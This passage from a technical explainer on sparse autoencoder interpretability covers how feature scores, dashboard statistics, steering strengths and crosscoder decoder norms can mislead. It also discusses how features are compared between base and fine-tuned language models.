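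Chen proposes copying the number and positions of marks from active passages onto inactive ones, but has not yet tested this. A simpler partial fix would be to count only activations above 0.3 times the passage's maximum when setting the number of marks.

### How much scores change between samples

Even with one method of choosing passages, a new random sample can reorder the features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means perfect agreement between runs, and values near 0 mean almost none:

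| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of examples | Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Random sample of examples | Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Source of text | Pythia-160M | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Source of text | Apertus-8B | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Wording of the description | Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Wording of the description | Apertus-8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

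Simulation scores depend much more on which examples the sample contains than on how the description is worded. On Pythia, the sample accounted for 59 percent of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE accounted for less than 7 percent. When a paper uses a single sample to conclude that one SAE is more interpretable than another, the difference in scores may come from the choice of examples.

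The mean detection score can stay nearly constant even when the best features change from sample to sample. Pythia's mean stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text, while the ten best features in different samples overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Each source had only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens. A feature with a firing rate of 0.01 percent would be active on only about 32 of those tokens, so larger samples would probably be more reliable.

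Van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting the text, the number of examples, how the pipeline selects them, the number of samples, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. Their list omits the threshold for an active token, which should be included because their own raw thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000 between the two models.

### What a dashboard's numbers refer to

Most people see these descriptions on a dashboard, a web page about one feature. According to *SAE Features* in Neuronpedia's documentation, the site's dashboards include statistics, the passages with the highest activations, the output tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, and a box for testing other text. Neuronpedia also gives the activation density, or firing rate.

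The maximum activation on a dashboard tends to rise with the number of active tokens in the sample, and that number varies widely. For a feature of Gemma 3 27B, Neuronpedia lists 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens, or about 122 million tokens of chat data. At the stated density of 0.001 percent, about 1,200 of those tokens are active. For a feature of another model, it lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens from a general text collection, or about 3.1 million tokens. At the stated density of 0.003 percent, about 94 of those are active.

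Histograms and highlight colours can make weak activations look stronger or weaker than they are. A histogram with ten bars of equal width has the same counts as the equal-width bands above, so without a logarithmic axis the bars in the upper half of the range are almost too short to see. Templeton and colleagues highlight tokens on a scale from white for no activation to orange for the strongest. If such a scale runs up to the feature's maximum of 10m, the median active token gets 7 percent of the full colour. If it runs up to the maximum in each passage, the strongest token in a passage that peaks at 0.7m looks as bright as the strongest token in a passage that peaks at 10m. Readers need the activation values as well as the colours to compare passages.

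A feature's description may cover only its strongest activations. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* setting for automatic descriptions shows the explainer the top activating passages, with 24 tokens around each peak. The *np_max-act-logits* setting adds the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. Someone who finds such a feature active at a tenth of its maximum is relying on a description based on much stronger activations.

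New activations can be compared with a dashboard's only if the text is also processed the same way. When Chen recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's stored passages, their median correlation with the site's values was 0.98 with the beginning-of-sequence token and 0.08 without it. When that token was missing, the first ordinary token had a residual-stream vector 29 times the median length and typically received 84 percent of the SAE's total activation.

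Neuronpedia's steering control uses raw coefficients. By default, according to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the site adds the vector times its strength, and a separate setting multiplies all strengths. A documented example with strength 38.5 and multiplier 4 therefore adds 154 times the vector. The formula does not include the feature's maximum activation or the norm of the residual stream. Each user-uploaded vector has its own default strength, such as 44 in the documentation's example and 55.75 for a Gemma 2 9B vector on the site.

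The same slider changes meaning with the steering method. Suppose the residual stream has a projection of 2 on a vector of length 1, and the user sets a strength of 5:

| Method | Role of the strength | New projection |
|---|---|---|
| Simple additive | Amount added | 7 |
| Orthogonal decomposition | Factor multiplying the projection | 10 |
| Projection cap | Limit on the projection | 5 |

The last row follows Lu and colleagues' formula, in which the cap is a minimum.

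Fixed labels for raw strengths are misleading because a coefficient that is large for one model can be small for another. *Feature Steering*, the documentation of another tool, calls coefficients of 0.1 to 5 subtle and 5 to 50 moderate, and describes them as compatible with Neuronpedia's scale. In the Eiffel Tower experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the model almost always produced gibberish above 20. In Gemma 2 2B, a coefficient of 50 would be only 6% of the mean norm that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured.

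### Three features on one prompt

Researchers often sort the features active on a prompt to find out what the model represents there, and the order depends on the unit. Take three features with unit decoder vectors and exponential activations, measured on 2.1 million tokens. A and B fire on 0.5 percent of tokens and C on 0.001 percent:

| Feature | Activation on prompt | Mean when active | Expected maximum | Fraction of maximum | Active quantile |
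|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 98 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 20 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | 3 | 1.25 | 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Feature A ranks first by raw activation, feature C by fraction of its maximum, and feature B by active quantile. A moves the reconstruction furthest, but its activation is ordinary for that feature, while B's is unusually strong for B. C's fraction is high mostly because C was active on only 21 tokens, so its recorded maximum is low. The small sample also makes C's quantile uncertain by about 6 percentage points, so the order of B and C by quantile could easily be wrong.

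Sorting features by activation can affect claims about what an SAE contains. To test which concepts had their own features, Templeton and colleagues ran prompts naming each concept, took the five features with the highest activations on the last token and checked their descriptions. They found features for about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although Claude could list all of them. A borough feature ranked sixth would have counted as missing, so a different unit could have changed the ranking and therefore the percentage.

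### Activation and effect on the output

None of these orders shows which features influence the model's answer. Templeton and colleagues measured influence by ablation, which sets a feature to zero at one token and records the change in the output. Their output measure was the difference between the model's scores for two possible next words. Ablation requires a separate run for every active feature at every position, so they also calculated a cheaper estimate, attribution:

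attribution = aᵢ × (g · dᵢ)

Here g is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the residual stream. Moving scale between the encoder and decoder doesn't change the product. In the example above, if g · d is 0.05 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.1 for C, the attributions are 0.6, 0.06 and 0.3. Ranking the features by attribution gives a fourth ordering: A, C, B.

On two prompts, activations had a correlation of 0.12 with ablation effects, while attributions had a correlation of 0.81. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and the output measure compared Sacramento with Albany. Features for the Los Angeles Lakers and California were among the five with the largest ablation effects, but ranked 70th and 97th by activation. Three of the ten features with the highest activations were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight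 of the ten with the highest attributions.

The other prompt quoted John as wanting to be alone and asked how he felt. Of the two features with the largest effects on the answer "sad", one represented a need to be alone and the other represented sadness. Several of the strongest activations were on the first token. Excluding those, the second and third features by average activation responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone".

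The arbitrary scale of SAE weights can't explain the low correlation, because Templeton and colleagues' activations already include the decoder vector's length. They don't include g · dᵢ, the output's sensitivity to each feature. Dividing each feature's activations by their maximum or converting them to quantiles doesn't add this sensitivity, and could help only if features with high maxima tended to have less influence per unit of activation.

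Templeton and colleagues also write that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour. That claim is compatible with the correlation of 0.12 if it refers to one feature at a time. Doubling a feature's activation doubles its attribution when the gradient stays the same, but a different feature with twice the activation may have no influence on the answer.

Two prompts are too few to establish either correlation in general, and Templeton and colleagues call the basketball example somewhat cherry-picked. Changing the comparison word sometimes brought up features broadly related to trivia questions or place names instead. The high correlation for attribution is still plausible, because ablation moves a feature by no more than its current activation, and Guo and colleagues found gradients accurate for pushes up to the maximum activation.

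## Claims that a feature is stronger in one model

Studies of fine-tuning (training a finished model further on narrower data) often compare the same feature in two models. A researcher might report that fine-tuning made a refusal feature stronger, or that a flattery feature is stronger in one model than in another. Such a claim needs a unit that means the same thing in both models and evidence that both measurements are of the same feature.

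### Four meanings of "stronger"

A feature can be stronger in one model in at least four ways:

- **Larger when active.** Its contribution size is higher on the tokens where it is nonzero.
- **Active more often.** Its firing rate is higher.
- **A larger share of the model's state.** Its norm fraction is higher. Variance shares measure something similar over a whole dataset, but they also depend on the firing rate.
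- **More effect on the output.** Removing the feature changes the model's answers more.

Each of these can change without the others. For example, fine-tuning could make a refusal feature fire on twice as many prompts without changing the size of its activations when it fires.

The choice of unit can change which model has the stronger feature, even on a single token. Suppose two models process the same sentence, and a feature for legal contracts is active on the same word in both. In model A, the feature's contribution size is 10, its largest recorded contribution is 20, and the residual-stream vector has length 100. In model B, the corresponding values are 4, 5 and 15.

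| Measure | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution size | 10 | 4 | A |
| Active percentile | 99th | 90th | A |
| Fraction of maximum | 10/20 = 0.50 | 4/5 = 0.80 | B |
| Norm fraction | 10/100 = 0.10 | 4/15 = 0.27 | B |

The norm fraction is higher in B because A's state is almost seven times as long. This difference in length is real, and it matters when comparing how much of each state the feature takes up.

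The fraction of the maximum may be higher in B only because B's feature was measured on fewer active tokens. If activations are exponentially distributed, A's percentile and maximum are consistent with a mean of 2.2 over about 5,600 active tokens, and B's with a mean of 1.7 over only about ten. With 5,600 active tokens, B's expected maximum would be about 16, and its fraction would fall from 0.80 to 0.25, below A's.

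None of the four rows accounts for how sensitive the output is to the feature. If a unit of contribution changes the output by 0.02 in A and by 0.1 in B, the feature's estimated effect is 0.2 in A and 0.4 in B. If the two sensitivities are swapped, the estimated effect is 1 in A and 0.08 in B.

### One SAE applied to both models

The simplest design is to run a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same text and pass both models' states through one SAE. Both measurements then use the same encoder row and decoder vector, so there are no features to match between SAEs and no arbitrary difference in scale. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies that used SAEs to look for the features whose activations differ most after fine-tuning.

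However, fine-tuning can change the length of the residual-stream vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and found larger norms in the chat model. Suppose all vectors become 10 percent longer and keep their directions. For a feature with an encoder bias of −2, this happens:

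| Encoder product before | Activation before | Activation after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 11.2 | +12% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.3 | +30% |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0.09 | Becomes active |

The feature seems to activate more strongly and more often, although the vectors' directions haven't changed. Dividing the activations by 1.1 afterwards doesn't correct this, because the bias did not grow with the input. Rescaling the tuned model's vectors before encoding them, as Lieberum and colleagues did for Gemma 2 9B, does correct it. But rescaling also hides any real change in length, so a careful comparison would report results with and without it.

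The SAE may also fit one model better than the other. An SAE trained on the base model has no feature for a direction that fine-tuning introduced. Part of the new component ends up in the error term, and part can activate existing features. If the new component has length 20 and a cosine of 0.3 with an old feature's encoder row of length 1, it adds 6 to that feature's input, so the old feature looks stronger in the tuned model. A higher FVU on the tuned model suggests this problem, and training the SAE on states from both models reduces it.

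This design fails for models trained independently. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, studies nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starting points and calls the result of using one copy's SAE on another catastrophic. The post attributes this to the copies learning the same features in randomly rotated coordinates. Two random directions in Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so an event that gives an encoder product of 10 in one copy would give roughly 0.4 in another.

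If two models are closely related, one SAE can support the claim that a feature activates more strongly or more often in one of them on a given text, provided the SAE fits both models similarly well and the difference remains after rescaling. Both models should be run on the same text. If each is run on its own answers, a higher firing rate may only mean that one model wrote more about the topic.

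### Separate SAEs shrink activations by different amounts

Unrelated models need an SAE each, and the two SAEs can measure the same event differently. One cause is shrinkage from an L1 penalty. In the simplest case, a feature has a decoder vector of length 1 and no overlap with others. Let s be its best contribution size, a the SAE's activation and λ the weight of the penalty. The loss is:

(s − a)² + λa

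The minimum is at a = s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every activation:

| Best size | Activation with λ = 1 | Activation with λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

If two identical models each had one of these SAEs, the feature would look 19 percent larger in the first model on strong events and 2.5 times as large on weaker ones. It would also seem to occur more often in the first model. If event sizes are exponentially distributed with a mean of 4, 88 percent of events stay above zero at λ = 1, compared with 61 percent at λ = 4.

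Dividing by the maximum doesn't correct this. If the largest event has size 10, an event of size 3 should have an activation 0.30 times the maximum, but the ratio is 0.26 in the first SAE and 0.125 in the second. Using the same λ for both models doesn't correct it either, because a fixed subtraction removes a larger fraction of the activation in a model with shorter vectors.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trace the problem to the encoder's two jobs. It decides which features are active, where a sparsity penalty is useful, and it estimates how large they are, where the penalty only adds bias. Their Gated SAE separates the jobs. Let u be the encoder product eᵢ · (x − b₀). The SAE calculates two numbers from it:

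- gate = u + first bias
- magnitude = ρu + second bias

Here ρ is a positive scale learned for each feature. If the gate value is above zero, the activation is the magnitude, with negative values set to zero. Otherwise the activation is zero. The L1 penalty applies only to positive gate values, so training can lower the penalty by shrinking the gate value without shrinking the magnitude. An additional loss term trains the gate values to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder. Without this term, nothing would train the gates to open for the right features.

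Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage with a number that is 1 for unbiased reconstructions and lower when reconstructions are systematically too short. Ordinary SAEs scored below 1, and their scores fell as the penalty grew. Gated SAEs scored about 1 and used about half as many active features for similar accuracy, but each training step took up to 50 percent more computation.

Multiplying the shrunken activations by a correction factor after training is a simpler remedy, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues found it insufficient because the L1 penalty can also worsen the directions that the encoder and decoder learn. Anyone comparing two models with ordinary L1 SAEs should therefore report shrinkage for both.

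### Matching features between SAEs

Features in separate SAEs have no common numbering, so researchers have to match them before comparing their strengths. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested matching under the easiest conditions. They trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights.

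The features were paired with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It was run once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Cosines ignore length, so scaling up a feature's encoder row and scaling down its decoder vector by the same factor, or the reverse, doesn't affect the result.

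By this rule, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each for a layer of Pythia 160M shared 42 percent of their features, and two with 131,000 each for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. SAEs overlapped less when they were wider or had more active features, and more when they were trained longer. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35 percent of features appeared in only one.

Many unmatched features are meaningful. For example, one Pythia SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on the detection test. Its best match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words.

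A missing match is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a feature. Comparing Llama with itself by the same criterion would make about 70 percent of the Llama features seem unique to one model.

Even when two features are successfully matched, comparing their sizes can be misleading. If a concept contributes 10 along one SAE's decoder vector, and the matched vector in the other SAE has a cosine of 0.7 with it, the best contribution along the second vector is 7. A larger SAE may also split a smaller SAE's single feature for a concept into several narrower features, each of which fires less often than the original.

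SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed better across seeds than TopK SAEs in Paulo and Belrose's tests, even at equal sparsity. However, the L1 penalty also causes shrinkage. Gated SAEs look like a good compromise, since they also agreed better than TopK SAEs in the same tests.

Good matches between released SAEs can also be misleading. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so two of those SAEs may match more closely than independently trained ones would.

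Independently trained models use different coordinates, so cosines between their weights mean little. Researchers can instead match features whose activations rise and fall together on the same text. In either case, the comparison needs two SAEs with different seeds for each model as a control. A matched feature is convincingly larger in one model only if the difference between models exceeds the difference between seeds. With that control, separate SAEs can support claims about the size, frequency and norm fraction of features that match well, but they can't show that a feature exists in only one model.

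### Crosscoders and relative decoder norm

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one set of features for both models. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024. It takes the states of both models on the same token, and its encoder combines them into one activation per feature:

f = ReLU(e_base · x_base + e_chat · x_chat + bias)

The crosscoder has two decoder vectors for each feature. It uses d_base to reconstruct the base model's state and d_chat to reconstruct the chat model's state.

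Because the two models share f, any difference in strength must be in the decoder vectors. If d_chat is twice as long as d_base, the feature contributes twice as much to the chat model's state as to the base model's on every token. Trading scale between encoder and decoder multiplies both decoder vectors by the same factor, so the ratio of their lengths doesn't change. Because this ratio is the same on every token, one crosscoder feature cannot be stronger in the chat model on questions and equally strong in both models elsewhere.

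The usual summary is the relative decoder norm. With L_base and L_chat for the lengths of the two decoder vectors, Minder and colleagues define it as:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (L_chat − L_base) / max(L_chat, L_base))

It is 0 if only the base model uses the feature, 0.5 if the lengths are equal and 1 if only the chat model uses it. Minder and colleagues call features above 0.9 chat-only, those below 0.1 base-only and those from 0.4 to 0.6 shared. Kassem and colleagues use the same name for a different formula, one vector's length divided by the sum of the two:

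| L_base / L_chat | Minder and colleagues | Chat vector's share of summed length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

A cut-off of 0.9 therefore allows the base vector to be up to 20 percent as long as the chat vector under one formula, and up to 11 percent under the other. With either formula, features labelled "chat-only" can still be weakly present in the base model.

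Relative decoder norm (Δ) compares the sizes of a feature's contributions in the two models, so a difference in the models' norms shifts it. If the chat model's hidden states are 25 percent longer and a feature makes up the same fraction of the norm in both models, Δ is 0.6, at the edge of the range for shared features. Minder and colleagues saw this kind of shift in their histogram. Dividing each decoder vector's length by its model's typical norm would make Δ compare fractions of the norm instead.

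### Features that only seem to belong to one model

Lindsey and colleagues took a base-model vector of length zero as a sign that a feature was new in the chat model. Minder and colleagues found two ways an L1 penalty produces such features even when the concept exists in both models.

They call the first one "complete shrinkage". The penalty is f × (L_base + L_chat). In the simple model above, it subtracts λ/2 from the contribution in each model separately. Suppose a concept contributes 4 in the chat model and 2 in the base model, and λ is 4. The crosscoder's contributions are then 2 and 0, so the concept appears to exist only in the chat model, although it is actually twice as strong there as in the base model, with a Δ of 0.75.

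In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active together. The penalty adds the lengths of the decoder vectors, so it is the same for this pair as for one shared feature. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60 percent of these pairs were mainly active in different contexts, so some may reflect a real change in when the models use a concept.

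BatchTopK discourages both artifacts. It doesn't penalise decoder vector length, and it limits how many features can be active, so splitting a concept across two features uses two of those slots instead of one.

To find the artifacts, Minder and colleagues fitted a separate scale for each model, a method they call latent scaling. They asked how well the feature's chat vector d, multiplied by its activation and a number β, explains each model's states. For a target vector yₙ on token n, the best β is:

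β = Σ fₙ (d · yₙ) / (‖d‖² × Σ fₙ²)

The ratio ν = β_base / β_chat is near 0 for a feature that is truly specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that is equally present in both models. Computing ν from the crosscoder's errors instead of the states reveals complete shrinkage, because the missing information is in the base model's error. The reconstruction used for this test omits the feature's own contribution. Computing ν from the reconstructions reveals latent decoupling, because other features already supply the information.

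A ratio of 0.5 between β_base and β_chat can mean that the base model's projection on the feature's decoder vector is half as large as the chat model's, or that it is equally large but occurs on half as many tokens. Suppose a feature with a unit decoder vector has f = 1 on four tokens, and the chat model's projection on that vector is 1 each time, so β_chat is 1. β_base is 0.5 if the base model's projection is 0.5 on all four tokens, and also if it is 1 on two tokens and 0 on the other two.

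A constant offset can also raise the ratio ν. If both models' mean states have a projection of 2 on the decoder vector and the feature adds 8 only in the chat model, ν is 2/10 instead of 0.

### How many features were artifacts

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. With an L1 penalty, 3,176 features were chat-only by relative decoder norm and 53,569 were shared. With BatchTopK, 134 were chat-only and 62,373 were shared. They also compared four other pairs of models, and counted a feature as falsely attributed to the tuned model if its ratio exceeded 0.6:

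| Tuned model | L1: tuned-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: tuned-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | None |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | None |

False claims that a feature is stronger in one model make up the largest share of such claims when fine-tuning was narrowest. This is because a model that has changed little has few new features to find, while the L1 penalty still produces artifacts.

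Fine-tuning may have changed more features in Gemma than the 134 counted with BatchTopK. When Minder and colleagues counted features with ratios below 0.4 instead, they found 979 with BatchTopK and 201 with L1. BatchTopK also favours shared features. It would select a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1 in a single model. A variant that selected features separately for each model found more chat-only features, but the number that passed the tests did not increase, and there was more decoupling.

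The count also depends on the training set-up. An earlier L1 crosscoder for the same two models and layer had 265 chat-only features out of 16,384, or 1.6 percent compared with 4.3 percent. Minder and colleagues suggest its smaller size and its training text as possible reasons. The text lacked the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and 40 percent of the chat-only features in their BatchTopK crosscoder were mainly active on such markers.

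### From decoder lengths to behaviour

Relative decoder norm doesn't measure effects on the output, so Minder and colleagues tested those separately. They took the base model's state, added the chat contributions of selected features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Then they measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own.

When 3,176 BatchTopK features were ranked by relative decoder norm, adding the more chat-specific half closed 50 percent of the gap on the first nine tokens measured in each answer, while adding the other half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half by decoder norm did no better than the bottom half, but ranking by latent scaling identified features that did nearly as well as BatchTopK's.

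Replacing all of the base model's features with the chat model's features closed 78 percent of the gap on those early tokens and 59 percent over whole answers. Substituting the chat model's error term closed slightly more of the gap over whole answers. Much of the difference between the models therefore lies outside the learned features, and a crosscoder can miss features that became stronger.

This is evidence about groups of features in the chat model. Comparing a single feature's effect in two models would require removing or adding it in each one. Kassem and colleagues do something close to this by steering the tuned model along a feature's decoder vector, then steering the base model the same way. If the base model shows the behaviour too, the direction already had that effect, and fine-tuning may only have made the model use it more often. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder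 alone can't distinguish a new feature from an old one with a changed activation pattern.

Kassem and colleagues designed their Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, where small changes add little to the reconstruction error and shared features take up most of the active places. They add a loss term for the difference between the two models' states:

‖(x_tuned − x_base) − Σ fᵢ(dᵢ,tuned − dᵢ,base)‖²

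Only 80 percent of the features can contribute to this sum. The other 20 percent are reserved for what the models share. The training data includes 200,000 prompts, half with answers from the base model and half with answers from the tuned one. Both models process all the answers, so a difference between their states doesn't come from different text.

In ten test models with known changes, such as false beliefs or a secret word, some of the three features with the highest relative decoder norm could produce or suppress the trained behaviour. These steering results are the main evidence. The number of model-specific features would mean little, because the design reserves most of the dictionary for differences between the models.

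Other recent designs also fix the relative decoder norm of some features in advance, so it is not a measurement for those features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares unrelated models and gives each one dedicated features whose decoder vectors in the other model are exactly zero. It also tests a design in which 10 percent of the features have identical decoder vectors in both models, so their relative decoder norm is always 0.5.

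*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts on each token. The relative decoder norms did not form three clear groups, so the paper moved the cut-offs to 0.3 and 0.7. It counts 18,940 features as shared, 910 as specific to the mixture-of-experts model, and many more than 910 as specific to the ordinary model. By Minder and colleagues' formula, a cut-off of 0.7 admits features whose decoder vector in the other model is up to 60 percent as long, so "stronger in one model" would describe many of them better than "specific to one model".

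A BatchTopK crosscoder can support the claim that a feature contributes more to one model's state than to the other's on the text used for training. Claims that a feature exists in only one model also require latent scaling, and claims about behaviour require an intervention.

### Comparing patterns across 27 SAEs

Some questions about several models don't require a common scale. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) studied how SAE features respond when someone rewrites a prompt without changing the request. They used 1,000 prompts, 27 SAEs and eight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt and type of change, they chose up to 20 features whose activations changed by a large amount and in the same direction across rewrites, then averaged the size of those changes.

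The SAEs' raw numbers were not comparable. The Mistral SAEs scale every token to a constant length, the Llama SAEs use scales calculated from a dataset, and the Gemma SAEs use the model's own scale. Mei and Ma therefore divided each SAE's average response to a type of change by that SAE's average over all six types:

| Change to the prompt | Normalised response |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence added | 1.47 |
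| Competing task added | 1.34 |
| Instruction about how to respond | 1.20 |
| Format wrapper, such as a label | 1.16 |
| Extra punctuation | 0.53 |
| Word replaced | 0.31 |

In all 27 SAEs, the first four types together produced larger responses than the last two.

The division removes any factor that multiplies all of an SAE's responses. For example, responses of 20 to each of the first four changes and 5 to each of the last two become 1.33 and 0.33, and so do responses of 2 and 0.5. The tenfold difference could come from the units, from longer residual-stream vectors, or from a model that really is more sensitive to rewording, and the division removes it in every case. Mei and Ma can therefore say that every SAE responds more to added context than to punctuation, but not that one model responds more than another.

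Normalised values also depend on one another, since they must average 1. If one model responds equally to six types of change, and a second model differs only in responding twice as strongly to the sixth, the other five values are 1 in the first model and 0.86 in the second, although both models respond equally to those five types.

Dividing by one number per SAE doesn't correct for differences in scale among its features, and these can affect which features count as large. Mei and Ma tested this by dividing each feature's changes by the root mean square of its activations on the original prompts. The gap between the first four types and the last two shrank from 0.87 to between 0.71 and 0.84, depending on the threshold for counting a response, but remained positive in every SAE. In a broader test of 25 combinations of summary and normalisation, replacing a word always produced the smallest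 response, but the full order of the six types stayed the same in only 17.

Larger feature responses did not reliably mean larger effects. Mei and Ma trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts from the SAE features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, then measured how much rewriting a prompt reduced the classifier's margin for the correct answer. The rank correlation between the size of the feature response and this reduction was 0.12 in Gemma and −0.03 in Llama.
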